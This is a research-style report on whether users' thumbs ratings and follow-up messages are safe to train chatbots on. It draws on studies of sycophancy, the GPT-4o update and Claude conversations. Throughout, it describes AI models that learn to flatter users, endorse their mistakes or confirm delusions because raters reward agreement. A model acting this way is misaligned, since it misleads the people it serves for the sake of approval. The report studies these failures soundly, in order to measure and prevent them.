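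Replies with above-average rewards gain probability and the others lose it. Now let $g(y)$ be 1 if the reply shows some behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's mistake, and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying both sides by $g(y)$ and adding up over all replies gives the change in how often the behaviour occurs:

$$\mathbb{E}_\beta[g] - \mathbb{E}_0[g] \approx \beta\,\text{Cov}_0(g, r).$$

The *covariance* on the right is positive if replies that show the behaviour tend to get higher rewards than other replies. If the behaviour occurs in a share $p$ of the original model's replies, the covariance equals $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the average rewards with and without it. The covariance can therefore be positive for agreement even if nobody intends to reward it, as long as agreement is slightly more common among the replies that people like.

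Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees with it 20% of the time. Raters prefer an agreeing reply to a correcting one 55% of the time, which is a reward gap of 0.2 under the Bradley-Terry model. For simplicity, assume that all agreeing replies earn one reward and all correcting replies earn another. The table shows how often the model agrees after training.

| Strength of training ($\beta$) | Agreement, by the approximation | Agreement, exactly |
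|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 40% |
| 10 | 52% | 65% |
| 20 | 84% | 93% |

Raters are almost evenly split in every row, but strong training on their slight preference for agreement makes the model agree with the false belief almost every time. If the model never agrees with the belief to begin with, the factor $p(1-p)$ is zero and even a biased reward has no effect, because there are no agreeing replies to reinforce.

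With strong training, the average reward gap may not determine whether the model learns to agree more or less. Shapira and colleagues show that a few agreeing replies with extremely high rewards can outweigh a lower average, because the formula's exponential gives them enormous weight. The formula also describes ideal training with unlimited data, which real training only approximates.

The covariance helps explain how OpenAI's changes could each have looked harmless. When an operator adds reward signals together, their covariances add too. Suppose the primary signal discourages sycophancy with a covariance of −0.05, and each of three changes raises the total by 0.02. Any one change brings the total to −0.03, so training still reduces sycophancy, but all three together bring it to +0.01, so training increases it. OpenAI's account includes no such figures, so this example shows only that the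 company's explanation is coherent.

Training on a reward can also increase something the reward doesn't measure. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the replies before the reward model scored them, yet the average number of emojis per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of training. They conclude that the chatbot was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. The experiment doesn't rule out that warm replies scored well and also tended to contain emojis, in which case rewarding warmth would also have increased emojis.

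Choosing the best of several candidate replies has a similar effect. Shapira and colleagues prove that this increases any behaviour over-represented among the highest-scoring candidates, and that the pressure grows with the number of candidates. Meta chooses training examples this way, so it can still pass on the biases in thumbs data. The effect is probably weaker than with a direct reward, because predicted thumbs-ups are only one of several scores.

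### Tests on existing reward models

Shapira and colleagues also measured how often reward models score agreement above correction. Their prompts were factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average.

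They then had a model produce several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the theory predicts, choosing from more candidates made agreement more common on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less common on the rest. These reward models favoured correction on most prompts, so optimising for them would not make a model more sycophantic on every prompt.

None of these tests used a reward based on thumbs data. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, because that person is more likely than an independent rater to share a misconception in the prompt. This would apply to thumbs ratings, since users nearly always rate replies to their own messages.

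In theory, an operator can cancel the effect by subtracting a penalty whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. In the invented example, a penalty of 0.2, equal to the reward gap, keeps agreement at 20% however strong the training is. But to apply the penalty, the operator must know which users are mistaken and which replies endorse the mistake. Thumbs data include neither, so the operator would need a separate source of truth to make the ratings safe to train on.

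### How people rate replies that take their side

The argument so far depends on users rating agreeable replies more highly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged that the person who posted the conflict was in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either affirmed their actions or agreed with the forum users.

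In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot had two versions, both running on GPT-4o. One had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, an earlier version of the paper).

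Participants rated the affirming replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality, depending on the experiment. They also trusted the affirming chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. But affirmation made them less inclined to repair the relationship. After the live conversations, people who had talked to the affirming chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. In the imagined conflicts, 75% of participants who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one.

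Affirmation therefore covaried positively with ratings, as amplification requires. Everyone in the experiments gave a rating, so self-selection can't explain the difference. The difference reflects label error at least in the imagined conflicts, where participants gave higher ratings to the reply that contradicted the forum's verdict. In the real conflicts, nobody established who was right, so some of the affirming replies may have been fair.

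The experiments had no neutral condition, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from liking affirmation and how much from disliking criticism. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. The distinction matters less for training, because a reward that penalises criticism also pushes a model towards affirmation. But the chatbots were at opposite extremes, so the difference between an affirming reply and a tactful correction could be smaller.

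Ratings depended on more than the content of the replies. In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written a reply and others that an AI had written the same reply. Participants rated its quality 0.64 points higher on a seven-point scale when they thought a person had written it. In the other such experiment, affirmation also raised the quality rating by 0.64 points.

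### Evidence of a smaller bias

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a weaker preference for agreement in three large collections of human comparisons. They used a language model to judge how much each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They measured the preference as the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

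| Source of the comparisons | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena (visitors) | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

In all three collections, the two replies most often agreed with the user equally. Much of the preference for agreement also concerned claims that were right. A user who is right should prefer a reply that says so, and training on that preference does no harm in itself. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that a general taste for flattery is too simple an explanation of sycophancy.

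The figures for invalid claims about morality or relationships are the closest match to Cheng and colleagues' experiments. They range from a strong preference for agreement on Chatbot Arena to a slight preference for less agreement in Community Alignment. The collections differ in their raters, prompts, instructions and models, and the comparison can't show which of these explains the range. Thumbs ratings, like Chatbot Arena votes, come from the people who asked the question, but they could still show a different preference for agreement.

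Ratings of technical help may be less biased than ratings of personal advice. In a study by Bo and colleagues, novice programmers rated sycophantic and corrective chatbots similarly. Such ratings would have a covariance with sycophancy near zero, so training on them would neither increase nor reduce it.

In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tracked how a bias grew during training. They had a language model write scoring rules based on values such as supportiveness and social harmony, then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the scores. For each of 20 values, they compared a rule that promoted the value with one that promoted its opposite. The rules that promoted the values produced more unwarranted agreement, and the average difference grew from 0.34 percentage points after 10 steps to 1.07 after 250, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. The increase was close to steady,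 which is roughly what the first-order formula predicts if each step adds a similar amount of pressure.

The researchers chose values likely to encourage agreement, whereas randomly chosen values sometimes increased agreement and sometimes reduced it. The result therefore supports the mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect would be in a product. It also shows that replacing users with an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove the bias. The rule for social harmony told the judge to reward avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

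### Whether a thumbs-down still finds faults

In its account, OpenAI defends thumbs data by saying that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". This is compatible with everything above, since a rating can be a good reason to look at an answer even if it is a poor reward for training.

The invented assistant from the start of the report gave 10,000 answers, 2,000 of them wrong. It received 60 thumbs-downs, 40 of them on wrong answers. A reviewer who read the 60 answers with a thumbs-down would find 40 errors, more than three times the 12 expected from reading 60 answers at random.

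But those 40 errors are only 2% of the total, and they are not a representative sample. Since users approved of 60% of the wrong answers, most of the errors would not have drawn a thumbs-down even if everyone had responded. These include most flattery and convincing mistakes. Thumbs-downs are better suited to faults that users recognise and dislike, such as Meta's characters answering in English when people wrote in Hindi, which Nie and colleagues fixed.

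User feedback may still have helped expose the problem with the GPT-4o update. OpenAI says it monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, over the weekend after the release, and decided by Sunday that the model wasn't working as it should. In its account, OpenAI doesn't separate thumbs ratings from other feedback. Written complaints can describe a fault that a thumbs rating can't, and a full release reaches far more people than a small test.

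Meta also tried predicting thumbs-downs, but it chose training examples using only its predictions of thumbs-ups and continued conversation, which were the most reliable. This gives little evidence about whether a person reading the replies that got thumbs-downs would find real faults in them.

Using thumbs data as a reward can make thumbs-downs less useful for finding faults. If training made the invented assistant's errors more convincing, so that users approved of 80% of them instead of 60%, thumbs-downs would fall from 60 to 40 with no reduction in errors. Reviewers checking those 40 answers would find only 20 errors, half as many as before. Thumbs-downs would also fall if training fixed some visible faults, and the operator couldn't tell from the ratings alone which had happened. This is a reason to keep ratings intended for finding faults out of the reward.

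## Who rates AI conversations: data from Anthropic, Google and a task assistant

Reviewers can find a fault through a thumbs-down only if the user who encountered it presses the button. Most users give no feedback, and how many do depends largely on how the product asks.

### Response rates with and without a request

Google's developers can use a coding assistant called Cider Chat in their code editor, and each of its replies has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) sampled 372 developers from those who had made more than ten requests to it over nine weeks in spring 2025. The developers sent about 36,000 messages in 6,300 conversations and used the buttons about 200 times, on 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. They had some reason to help improve the tool, since they used it regularly and it came from their own employer,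 but Nam and colleagues think they lacked the motivation to interrupt their work to rate replies.

Users rate more conversations when the assistant asks them to. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,000 conversations with TWIZ-v2, an assistant that guided users of Amazon's Alexa devices through recipes and do-it-yourself jobs. At the end of a conversation, it asked for a rating from 1 to 5, which users could decline to give. They rated 16.7% of the conversations, compared with 2% at Google. In the ChatGPT collection that *Feedback by Design* cites, just under 4% of conversations had any feedback.

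The rate would probably be lower if it covered everyone who opened the assistant. Ferreira and colleagues left out conversations with fewer than three turns, and those in which more than a tenth of the turns had nothing to do with the assistant's purpose, such as requests for music. The data therefore leave out people who gave up at once, who may have been among the least satisfied. Even with these exclusions, users left five out of six conversations unrated.

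### The task assistant's ratings and outside annotators

Ratings of TWIZ-v2 averaged 3.44 and clustered at 1 and 5, with most above 3. Ferreira and colleagues infer that people mainly respond after a very good or very bad experience, the reporting bias that Microsoft warns designers about. But people may also pick the ends of a scale when their opinions are mild. Collecting ratings from people who would not normally volunteer them could help distinguish between the two explanations.

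The ratings seem to record whether users got something done. Users who didn't start a task gave an average rating of 3.05, those who started one gave 3.84, and those who finished gave 4.17. Of 39 conversation features, progress through the task had the strongest correlation with the rating, but it was still weak at 0.26.

Ferreira and colleagues also asked three annotators to read 100 of the rated conversations and score them from the user's point of view. The researchers counted scores of 1 and 2 as negative and the rest as positive. The annotators agreed with one another 80% of the time (kappa 0.59), but with the users only 61% of the time (kappa 0.22). The rank correlation, which measures how similarly two people order the same items, was 0.70 between annotators and 0.24 between annotators and users.

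Ferreira and colleagues attribute this to stricter annotators, whose average rating was 2.7, compared with 3.4 for users. But 3.4 is the average for all the rated conversations. The 100 that the annotators read included 20 at each user rating from 1 to 5, so the users' average for those was 3.0, and the gap is 0.3 instead of 0.7. Strictness also can't explain the low rank correlation, because taking the same amount off every score would leave the conversations in the same order.

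More likely, the two groups were judging different things. A user knows what she wanted, how long she waited for a reply and perhaps how the meal turned out, and the transcript may show none of this. The comparison can't show which group was more accurate, because nobody checked whether the assistant's instructions were correct. It does suggest that an operator can't replace missing user ratings by having annotators read the unrated conversations, because the annotators' scores would measure something different, however well they agreed with one another.

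### Claude conversations that risked misleading the user

Anthropic keeps rated Claude conversations longer than unrated ones, so a study of how use has changed over a year has to rely on conversations that users chose to rate. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, sampled 563,612 of these, about 43,000 for each month from October 2024 to October 2025 and fewer for November 2025. Users rated 75.7% of the conversations positively in the first month and 79.8% over the whole sample.

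The study concerns what its authors call *situational disempowerment*. A conversation disempowers people in this sense if it leaves them with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really theirs, or acting against their own values. Since a transcript rarely reveals what someone values, Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for this. They had a model, Claude Opus 4.5, grade each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales:

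- **Reality distortion:** for example, the chatbot confirms a user's belief that a network of people is following him.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user asks who is in the right, and the chatbot declares her partner "toxic" without asking what matters to her.
- **Action distortion:** the chatbot writes a user's messages to someone he is dating, and he sends them word for word.

More than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels, so the grades are better for comparing large groups than for judging single conversations.

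Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average rated conversation. This held in every subject area the researchers examined. Users rated whole conversations, so they may have been responding to something other than the distorting passage. No one knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. But if users had noticed the distortion and disliked it, these conversations should have scored below average.

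### Approval after apparent harm

A smaller group of conversations showed signs that the harm had happened. The share of positive ratings was again above average where users appeared to have adopted a false belief because of the chatbot, but well below average where they appeared to have acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't their own.

The definitions explain much of this contrast. The grading model counted a conversation as actual action distortion only if it found that the user regretted something and blamed the chatbot's influence, so these users had by definition noticed the harm. One summary of such conversations describes people who had sent messages the chatbot drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". For false beliefs, the user only had to have accepted the belief and acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship, and most of these users went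 on believing. We therefore can't learn much from the comparison about which kind of harm is worse or more common. It does suggest that approval falls when users recognise that something has gone wrong but can stay high when they don't.

If a man thinks that strangers are following him and his chatbot replies "CONFIRMED", the reply looks correct to him. His thumbs-up is sincere, and he would also rate the reply as accurate if a form asked him. The grading model had only his account, so it couldn't establish that nobody was following him. Some of the beliefs it counted as false may have been true, but probably not many, since the summaries describe coordinated surveillance by intelligence agencies and dead people who had come back as stalkers.

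Reviewers who read only conversations with a thumbs-down also miss faults of this kind. Suppose that 80% of rated conversations have a thumbs-up and the rest have a thumbs-down. Suppose also that 1% of rated conversations confirm a delusion, and that 85% of those have a thumbs-up. Conversations that confirm a delusion then make up $0.01 \times 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75\%$ of those with a thumbs-down. Reviewers would find a quarter fewer of them there than in the same number of rated conversations picked at random.

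Training directly on such approval would be a bad idea, although preference models need not reproduce it. In a test with 360 synthetic conversations, a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged distorting replies.

### How the pool of raters can drift

The positive share of Claude's ratings fell to 72.8% in December 2024, then rose to 81.7% by April 2025 and 83.7% by October 2025. Better answers, more flattering answers or a change in who responds could have caused the rise, and the thumbs data can't rule out the last of these. For example, if 94% of users were satisfied throughout, but dissatisfied users went from being five times as likely as satisfied users to respond to three times as likely, the positive share would have risen from about 76% to 84% with no change in anyone's opinion.

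The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the same year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the pool of raters may have changed as models improved. People who used to press thumbs-down when Claude failed at a basic task may no longer have a reason to. Conversations about relationships or mental health would then make up a larger share of rated conversations, even if their number hadn't grown. Consistent with this, the share of rated conversations about software development fell.

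A fall in complaints could account for only part of the increase. Of every 100 ratings in October 2024, about 76 were thumbs-ups and 24 were thumbs-downs. If thumbs-ups had stayed the same, thumbs-downs would have had to fall to about 15 to produce the positive share of a year later. The total would then be about 90, so if the number of conversations in a group stayed the same, the group's share of the total would grow by about a tenth. The timing also fits poorly, since most of the rise in the positive share came before May 2025 and the distortion measures rose fastest after it.

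Sharma and colleagues also found that the potential for distortion rose within the riskier subject areas, so a shift between subjects can't fully explain the increase. Perhaps new users arrived, existing users became more willing to confide in a chatbot, or the models released that May behaved differently. The researchers don't choose between these explanations. To find out which is right, an operator would need a random sample of conversations from each period, whether or not users rated them, and would have to start saving samples before the question came up.

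The same study suggests that rated conversations are unusual. Among 1.5 million ordinary Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, 0.048% showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief. Among rated conversations, the rate reached about 1% in August 2025, roughly twenty times higher. Sharma and colleagues warn against comparing such rates directly, and the figures come from different months, with August near the peak. Long conversations may also be more likely both to show these signs and to be rated. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much more often misled users give ratings, but it is a strong reason not to treat rated conversations as typical.

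### Feedback in the user's next message

Users who don't click a rating button may still react to a reply in their next message. Nam and colleagues used a model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to classify the tone of each developer's message as a possible verdict on the previous reply. The method could score 83% of messages, excluding the first in each conversation because it has no earlier reply. About 7% of all messages were negative in tone, 1% were positive and 75% were neutral. The 8% that were positive or negative amount to more than 13 times the rate of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

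The researchers first checked the classifications against thumbs ratings. Only 32 turns had both a rating and a message that was positive or negative in tone. The two were significantly associated ($p < 0.01$), but the sample was small and limited to people willing to use the buttons. Nam and a co-author also labelled 50 messages from each category themselves, using the surrounding messages as context. They agreed well with each other (kappa 0.72), and after they resolved their differences, the model's label matched theirs 75% of the time. Agreement with the model was highest for negative messages (85%) and lowest for positive ones (69%). About nine in ten scored messages in the full data were neutral, so a test with equal numbers of each kind doesn't show how accurate the method would be over a whole log.

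Developers often paste error messages into the chat, and the model at first misclassified these as annoyance, so the researchers added a step to separate the developer's own words from the computer's output. Nam and colleagues also point out that a developer may be frustrated by a correct reply that he doesn't understand, or pleased with a plausible one that contains a subtle mistake. The tone of a message is therefore an unreliable sign of whether a reply was correct, for the same reason that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is.

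Tone is also subject to self-selection. Developers usually have to write again after a bad reply to get a better one, but can stop after a good one. Conversations with a negative tone averaged about ten turns, compared with six for positive and four for neutral ones. Tone also depends on temperament, since only some people thank a machine. Developers with a more positive average tone were somewhat more likely to use the tool again in the following four weeks (correlation 0.15). Nam and colleagues recommend the method mainly as a filter for finding conversations worth reading, and their evidence supports that use better than it would support a satisfaction score.

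### Why this feedback is hard to train on

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked at the content of users' next messages instead of their tone. They counted a message as negative feedback if the user rephrased the request, pointed out a mistake (with or without a correction), or asked for something that was missing. One of their examples, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", is polite, and Google would probably count it as neutral.

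Feedback is very common under this wider definition. The researchers labelled each message in 109 conversations from two public collections. WildChat contains conversations with a GPT service that was free to people who shared their logs, and LMSYS contains conversations from the Chatbot Arena website. In WildChat, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback, and in LMSYS 43 of 74 did. The LMSYS figure is too high to be typical because earlier researchers had already found feedback in those conversations. Nearly all the feedback in later turns was negative.

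Some of the praise came from people who were trying to get around a model's safety rules. Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 requests that led to praise with 1,000 random ones in both LMSYS and WildChat, and found that the praised requests were slightly more toxic. In some examples they read, users praised the model for not refusing an improper request. Many of the praised requests in LMSYS were such attempts, and the praise was meant more to encourage the model to continue than to judge its answer. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were the best written on average, perhaps because people were pleased when the model handled something difficult. An operator who pooled the two collections would treat both kinds of praise as the same signal.

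Refusals accounted for little of the negative feedback. They made up about 2.5% of responses in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, and were no more common before complaints than before other messages. Most complaints in these collections were about answers the user found unsatisfactory.

Finding such feedback automatically is difficult. With the researchers' instructions, GPT-4o-mini found 36% of the feedback messages in the fully labelled conversations, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback. Two researchers who labelled the same conversations agreed fairly well (kappa 0.70), so the task is clear enough for people. The comparisons above, which cover thousands of requests, depend on this detector.

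Liu and colleagues then tried to improve two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, with 7 billion parameters each. They collected requests whose answers had drawn a complaint, had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, and trained the small models on these. In one version they gave GPT-4o-mini the complaint along with the request, and in the other they gave it only the original request. The table gives the trained models' scores on two benchmarks, both scored by GPT-4. MT-Bench has 80 short questions that people wrote for the benchmark, and WildBench has longer requests from real users.

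| Model and source of requests | MT-Bench, without and with the complaint | WildBench, without and with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 to 6.68 | 28.7 to 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 to 6.86 | 28.0 to 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 to 5.86 | 49.0 to 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 to 6.32 | 51.7 to 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped on the short questions in three of four cases and hurt on the longer requests in all four. On WildBench, training on new answers to random requests did at least as well as training on the requests that had drawn complaints, although some differences were tiny. The requests that drew complaints were therefore not especially useful training examples for that benchmark.

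Liu and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, whereas a model trained this way learns to guess at unstated wishes. In the plot example, if the user asked only for a plot, one without a y-axis label may have been an appropriate reply. The follow-up adds a requirement, and a model trained to meet it in advance will also add labels for people who don't want them. The experiments used small models and conversations with systems from about 2023, so newer models might make better use of complaints. But a model of any size would have trouble telling from the log alone whether a follow-up corrects a mistake or changes the request.

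### Rated conversations compared with all conversations

To measure self-selection, an operator needs to know something about the conversations that nobody rated. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, makes this possible by using two random samples of American users' conversations with Bing Copilot from January to September 2024. The first contains about 100,000 conversations drawn from all of them, and the second contains about 100,000 drawn from those that received at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Because the selection bias in the second sample could be strong, the researchers used it only for the users' ratings and did most of their analysis on the first.

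The researchers sorted the conversations by work activity and calculated the share of ratings that were positive for each. A language model also judged whether Copilot had completed the user's task, which it could do even for unrated conversations. Activities with higher completion rates tended to have a higher share of positive ratings (correlation above 0.75). Both measures were low for making images and analysing data.

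This is good evidence that thumbs can help an operator identify which activities a system handles badly. It is little evidence about self-selection, because an error that affects all activities alike barely lowers the correlation. Suppose users are satisfied with 90% of answers in one activity, 80% in a second and 60% in a third, and that dissatisfied users are five times as likely to respond in all three. The positive shares are then 64%, 44% and 23%. They correlate with the true figures at 0.99, even though they are 26 to 37 points too low. The correlation would be much lower only if self-selection were stronger in some activities than in others.

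A more direct test is to run the same model over both samples and compare the completion rates. If rated conversations had a much lower rate than random ones, failed tasks would be over-represented among them. This test depends on how accurately the model judges completion. Tomlinson and colleagues call their model's judgements an imperfect proxy, and cite a check on WildChat conversations in which the model agreed little with people (kappas of 0.29 and 0.12). The people also agreed little with one another (0.25), which suggests that it is often unclear from a transcript whether a task was completed.

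*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI's researchers, reports a similar match between users' feedback and a model's estimates of their satisfaction. The study sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations and classified one message from each by what the user wanted. Users asked for information or advice in 49% of messages, asked ChatGPT to produce something, such as an email or code, in 40%, and only expressed a view or feeling in 11%. By both measures, requests for information or advice got higher quality ratings than requests to produce something.

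The two measures aren't fully independent, since the model also read the next two messages in the conversation, which could show the user's reaction. If a user believes a wrong answer and says thank you, both measures will record a success. Chatterji and colleagues take the result as a sign that ChatGPT is especially valuable for supporting decisions, which may be true. But advice is harder for users to check than an email ChatGPT wrote for them, so some of the difference in ratings could come from errors they didn't notice.

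### Whether self-selection runs in the same direction everywhere

The balance of favourable and unfavourable feedback varies greatly between these sources.

| Source | Form of feedback | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Thumbs | 80% favourable |
| TWIZ-v2 | Rating from 1 to 5, on request | Mostly favourable |
| Google's coding assistant | Tone of the next message | About 7 unfavourable to 1 favourable |
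| WildChat and LMSYS | Content of the next message | Mostly unfavourable |

Much of this is probably due to the form of feedback. Someone who types a complaint may get a better answer within seconds, while someone who types praise gains nothing unless they are trying to coax the model into something. A thumbs up or down doesn't affect the current task, so thumbs have no such tilt towards complaints. The products, users and years also differ, so a fair test would compare thumbs and messages from the same people on the same replies. In Google's data, only 32 turns had both a thumb and a clearly positive or negative message to compare.

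We also can't tell from the balance of ratings whether satisfied or dissatisfied users were more likely to respond, because that depends on what the silent users thought. Claude's positive share of 79.8% is consistent with either. If 95% of all users were satisfied, then dissatisfied users were 4.8 times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, and the positive share understates satisfaction. It overstates satisfaction if only 60% were satisfied, since satisfied users would then have been 2.6 times as likely to respond. Sharma and colleagues expect both very helpful and very bad conversations to be overrepresented among those rated, which could push the positive share either way.

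These data therefore don't justify assuming that unhappy users are always more likely to give feedback, or that happy users are. An operator shouldn't take the ratio between unhappy and happy users' response rates from another product, or reuse an old figure for the same product after its models and users have changed. To estimate the ratio, the operator has to ask people who received an answer but gave no feedback what they thought of it.

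## Three studies that measured the people who had stayed silent

Researchers outside AI have found three ways to learn what silent people think. They have asked people to rate items chosen at random, offered money to those who had not responded, and compared voluntary answers with an official count that covers everyone.

### Yahoo's randomly chosen songs

Listeners to LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service, could rate the song that was playing from one to five stars, and their ratings influenced what their personal station played. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) compared these voluntary ratings with ratings of songs that the researchers had picked at random.

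In the United States, 35,786 listeners joined the study through a link in the player over three weeks in August and September 2006. Each was offered 30-second clips of ten songs, picked at random from a set of 1,000, and rated the songs on the usual scale. The main analysis covers the 5,400 people who had already rated at least ten songs voluntarily. They gave four or five stars many times less often to the random songs than to the songs they had rated voluntarily.

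The gap came mainly from which songs had received ratings, rather than from people rating more harshly during the study. In about 1,700 cases, a participant had already rated one of the random songs while using the radio, and the two ratings agreed well.

Marlin and colleagues used data from 400 of the participants to estimate how likely listeners were to have voluntarily rated a song, depending on how much they liked it. The chance was 1.4% for a song the listener would give one star, 1.1% for two stars, 2.7% for three, 6.3% for four and 22.5% for five. Listeners were 16 times as likely to have rated a five-star song as a one-star song.

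Much of that difference probably arose because the station seldom played songs that people hated. When the researchers asked listeners how often they rated the songs they heard, 94% said "very often" for songs they loved, 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. If these reports are roughly right, listeners rated most of the songs they hated when they heard them, and those with middling opinions were the most likely to stay silent. An AI operator shouldn't apply the 16-fold figure to silent users, because they have received an answer, while the songs that LaunchCast never played are more like questions that people never asked the assistant.

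The songs were a random sample, but the people had chosen to click the link. The main analysis also left out anyone with fewer than ten voluntary ratings. It therefore shows what people who rate some songs think of the songs they leave unrated, and provides little evidence about people who never rate anything. Marlin and colleagues concede that the difference between the two sets of ratings doesn't by itself prove that ratings were missing not at random. They also rely on the listeners' own reports, in which 65% said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it.

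The random ratings still supplied information that a model couldn't extract from a far larger number of voluntary ones. Marlin and colleagues trained a model on about 218,000 voluntary ratings and used it to predict how people would rate the random songs. Its predictions were off by 1.21 stars on average. When they gave the model the response chances estimated from the 400 participants, the error fell to 0.71. When the model had to learn those chances with the same estimates as a guide, it did better than the original model but much worse than with the estimates fixed. It tended to treat nearly all the missing ratings as two stars.

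### Airbnb's coupon

From April 2014 to May 2016, Airbnb ran an experiment on 654,868 listings that had been booked but had no reviews. It sent a reminder to guests who had not reviewed their stay about eight or nine days after leaving. For a random half of the listings, the reminder also offered a $25 coupon in exchange for a review. *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022) reports that 24.2% of guests left a review after the ordinary reminder and 37.1% after the coupon offer.

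The average rating was 4.48 stars without the coupon and 4.41 with it. The 4.41 average includes both the extra reviews and those guests would have left anyway. Because Airbnb assigned the coupon at random, subtracting the rates in the group without it from those in the group with it isolates the extra reviews. This assumes that the coupon discouraged nobody from reviewing and did not change the ratings of guests who would have reviewed without it. The table shows the result for the roughly 42,000 reviews the coupon added.

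| Rating | Reviews after a reminder alone | Reviews added by the coupon |
|---|---|---|
| 5 stars | 63% | 49% |
| 4 stars | 28% | 36% |
| 3 stars | 6% | 11% |
| 2 stars | 2% | 2% |
| 1 star | 2% | 2% |
| Average | 4.48 | 4.28 |

The guests whom the coupon persuaded to leave a review were less enthusiastic than the others, giving more three- and four-star ratings, but they gave about the same share of one- and two-star ratings. Fradkin and Holtz found no sign that the coupon had attracted stricter reviewers, judging by the ratings these guests had given on earlier trips. It did attract reviewers who spent less, as the reviewed trips in the coupon group cost $606 on average, compared with $639 in the other group.

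Even with the coupon, 63% of the silent guests left no review, and trips that had led to a complaint to Airbnb were less likely to be reviewed. Those who stayed silent may therefore have been less satisfied than those who took the coupon. The experiment also leaves out guests who reviewed promptly, so it compares two groups of late reviewers.

Fradkin and Holtz then looked at what the extra reviews changed. Over the next 120 days, listings in the coupon group received about 1% more bookings, but for shorter stays, and neither total nights nor revenue changed significantly. Other reviews soon arrived in both groups, so the typical listing with the coupon got its first review only six days sooner. One rating could also hardly alter what later guests saw, because Airbnb showed a star rating only after a listing had three ratings, and rounded the average to the nearest half star.

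The extra reviews may have done slight harm. People who later stayed at listings in the coupon group booked an average of 5.51 nights on Airbnb over the following year, compared with 5.59 for the other group. A possible reason is that a five-star rating given for a coupon was a little less informative. After a five-star first review, later guests gave slightly lower ratings if the listing was in the coupon group. Fradkin and Holtz advise caution about this result, because a comparison limited to listings with a certain rating is no longer randomised. An operator who pays for labels has reason to check whether they are as informative as voluntary ones. The researchers worked for Airbnb during part of the project and have held its stock, though their findings are unfavourable to the programme.

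### Vaccination surveys and the official count

An official count can reveal the error in a survey because it includes the people who didn't respond. In early 2021, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the number of adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, while several surveys were asking adults whether they had. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three of these surveys with the CDC's figures.

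| Survey | How it found people | Responses | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | Invitations in Facebook's news feed | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | Texts and emails to households | 75,000 a round | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | A standing panel recruited by post | 1,000 a round | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate, and its stated margin of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. Delphi-Facebook's margins were too small to see on a chart, yet its estimates were the furthest from the truth.

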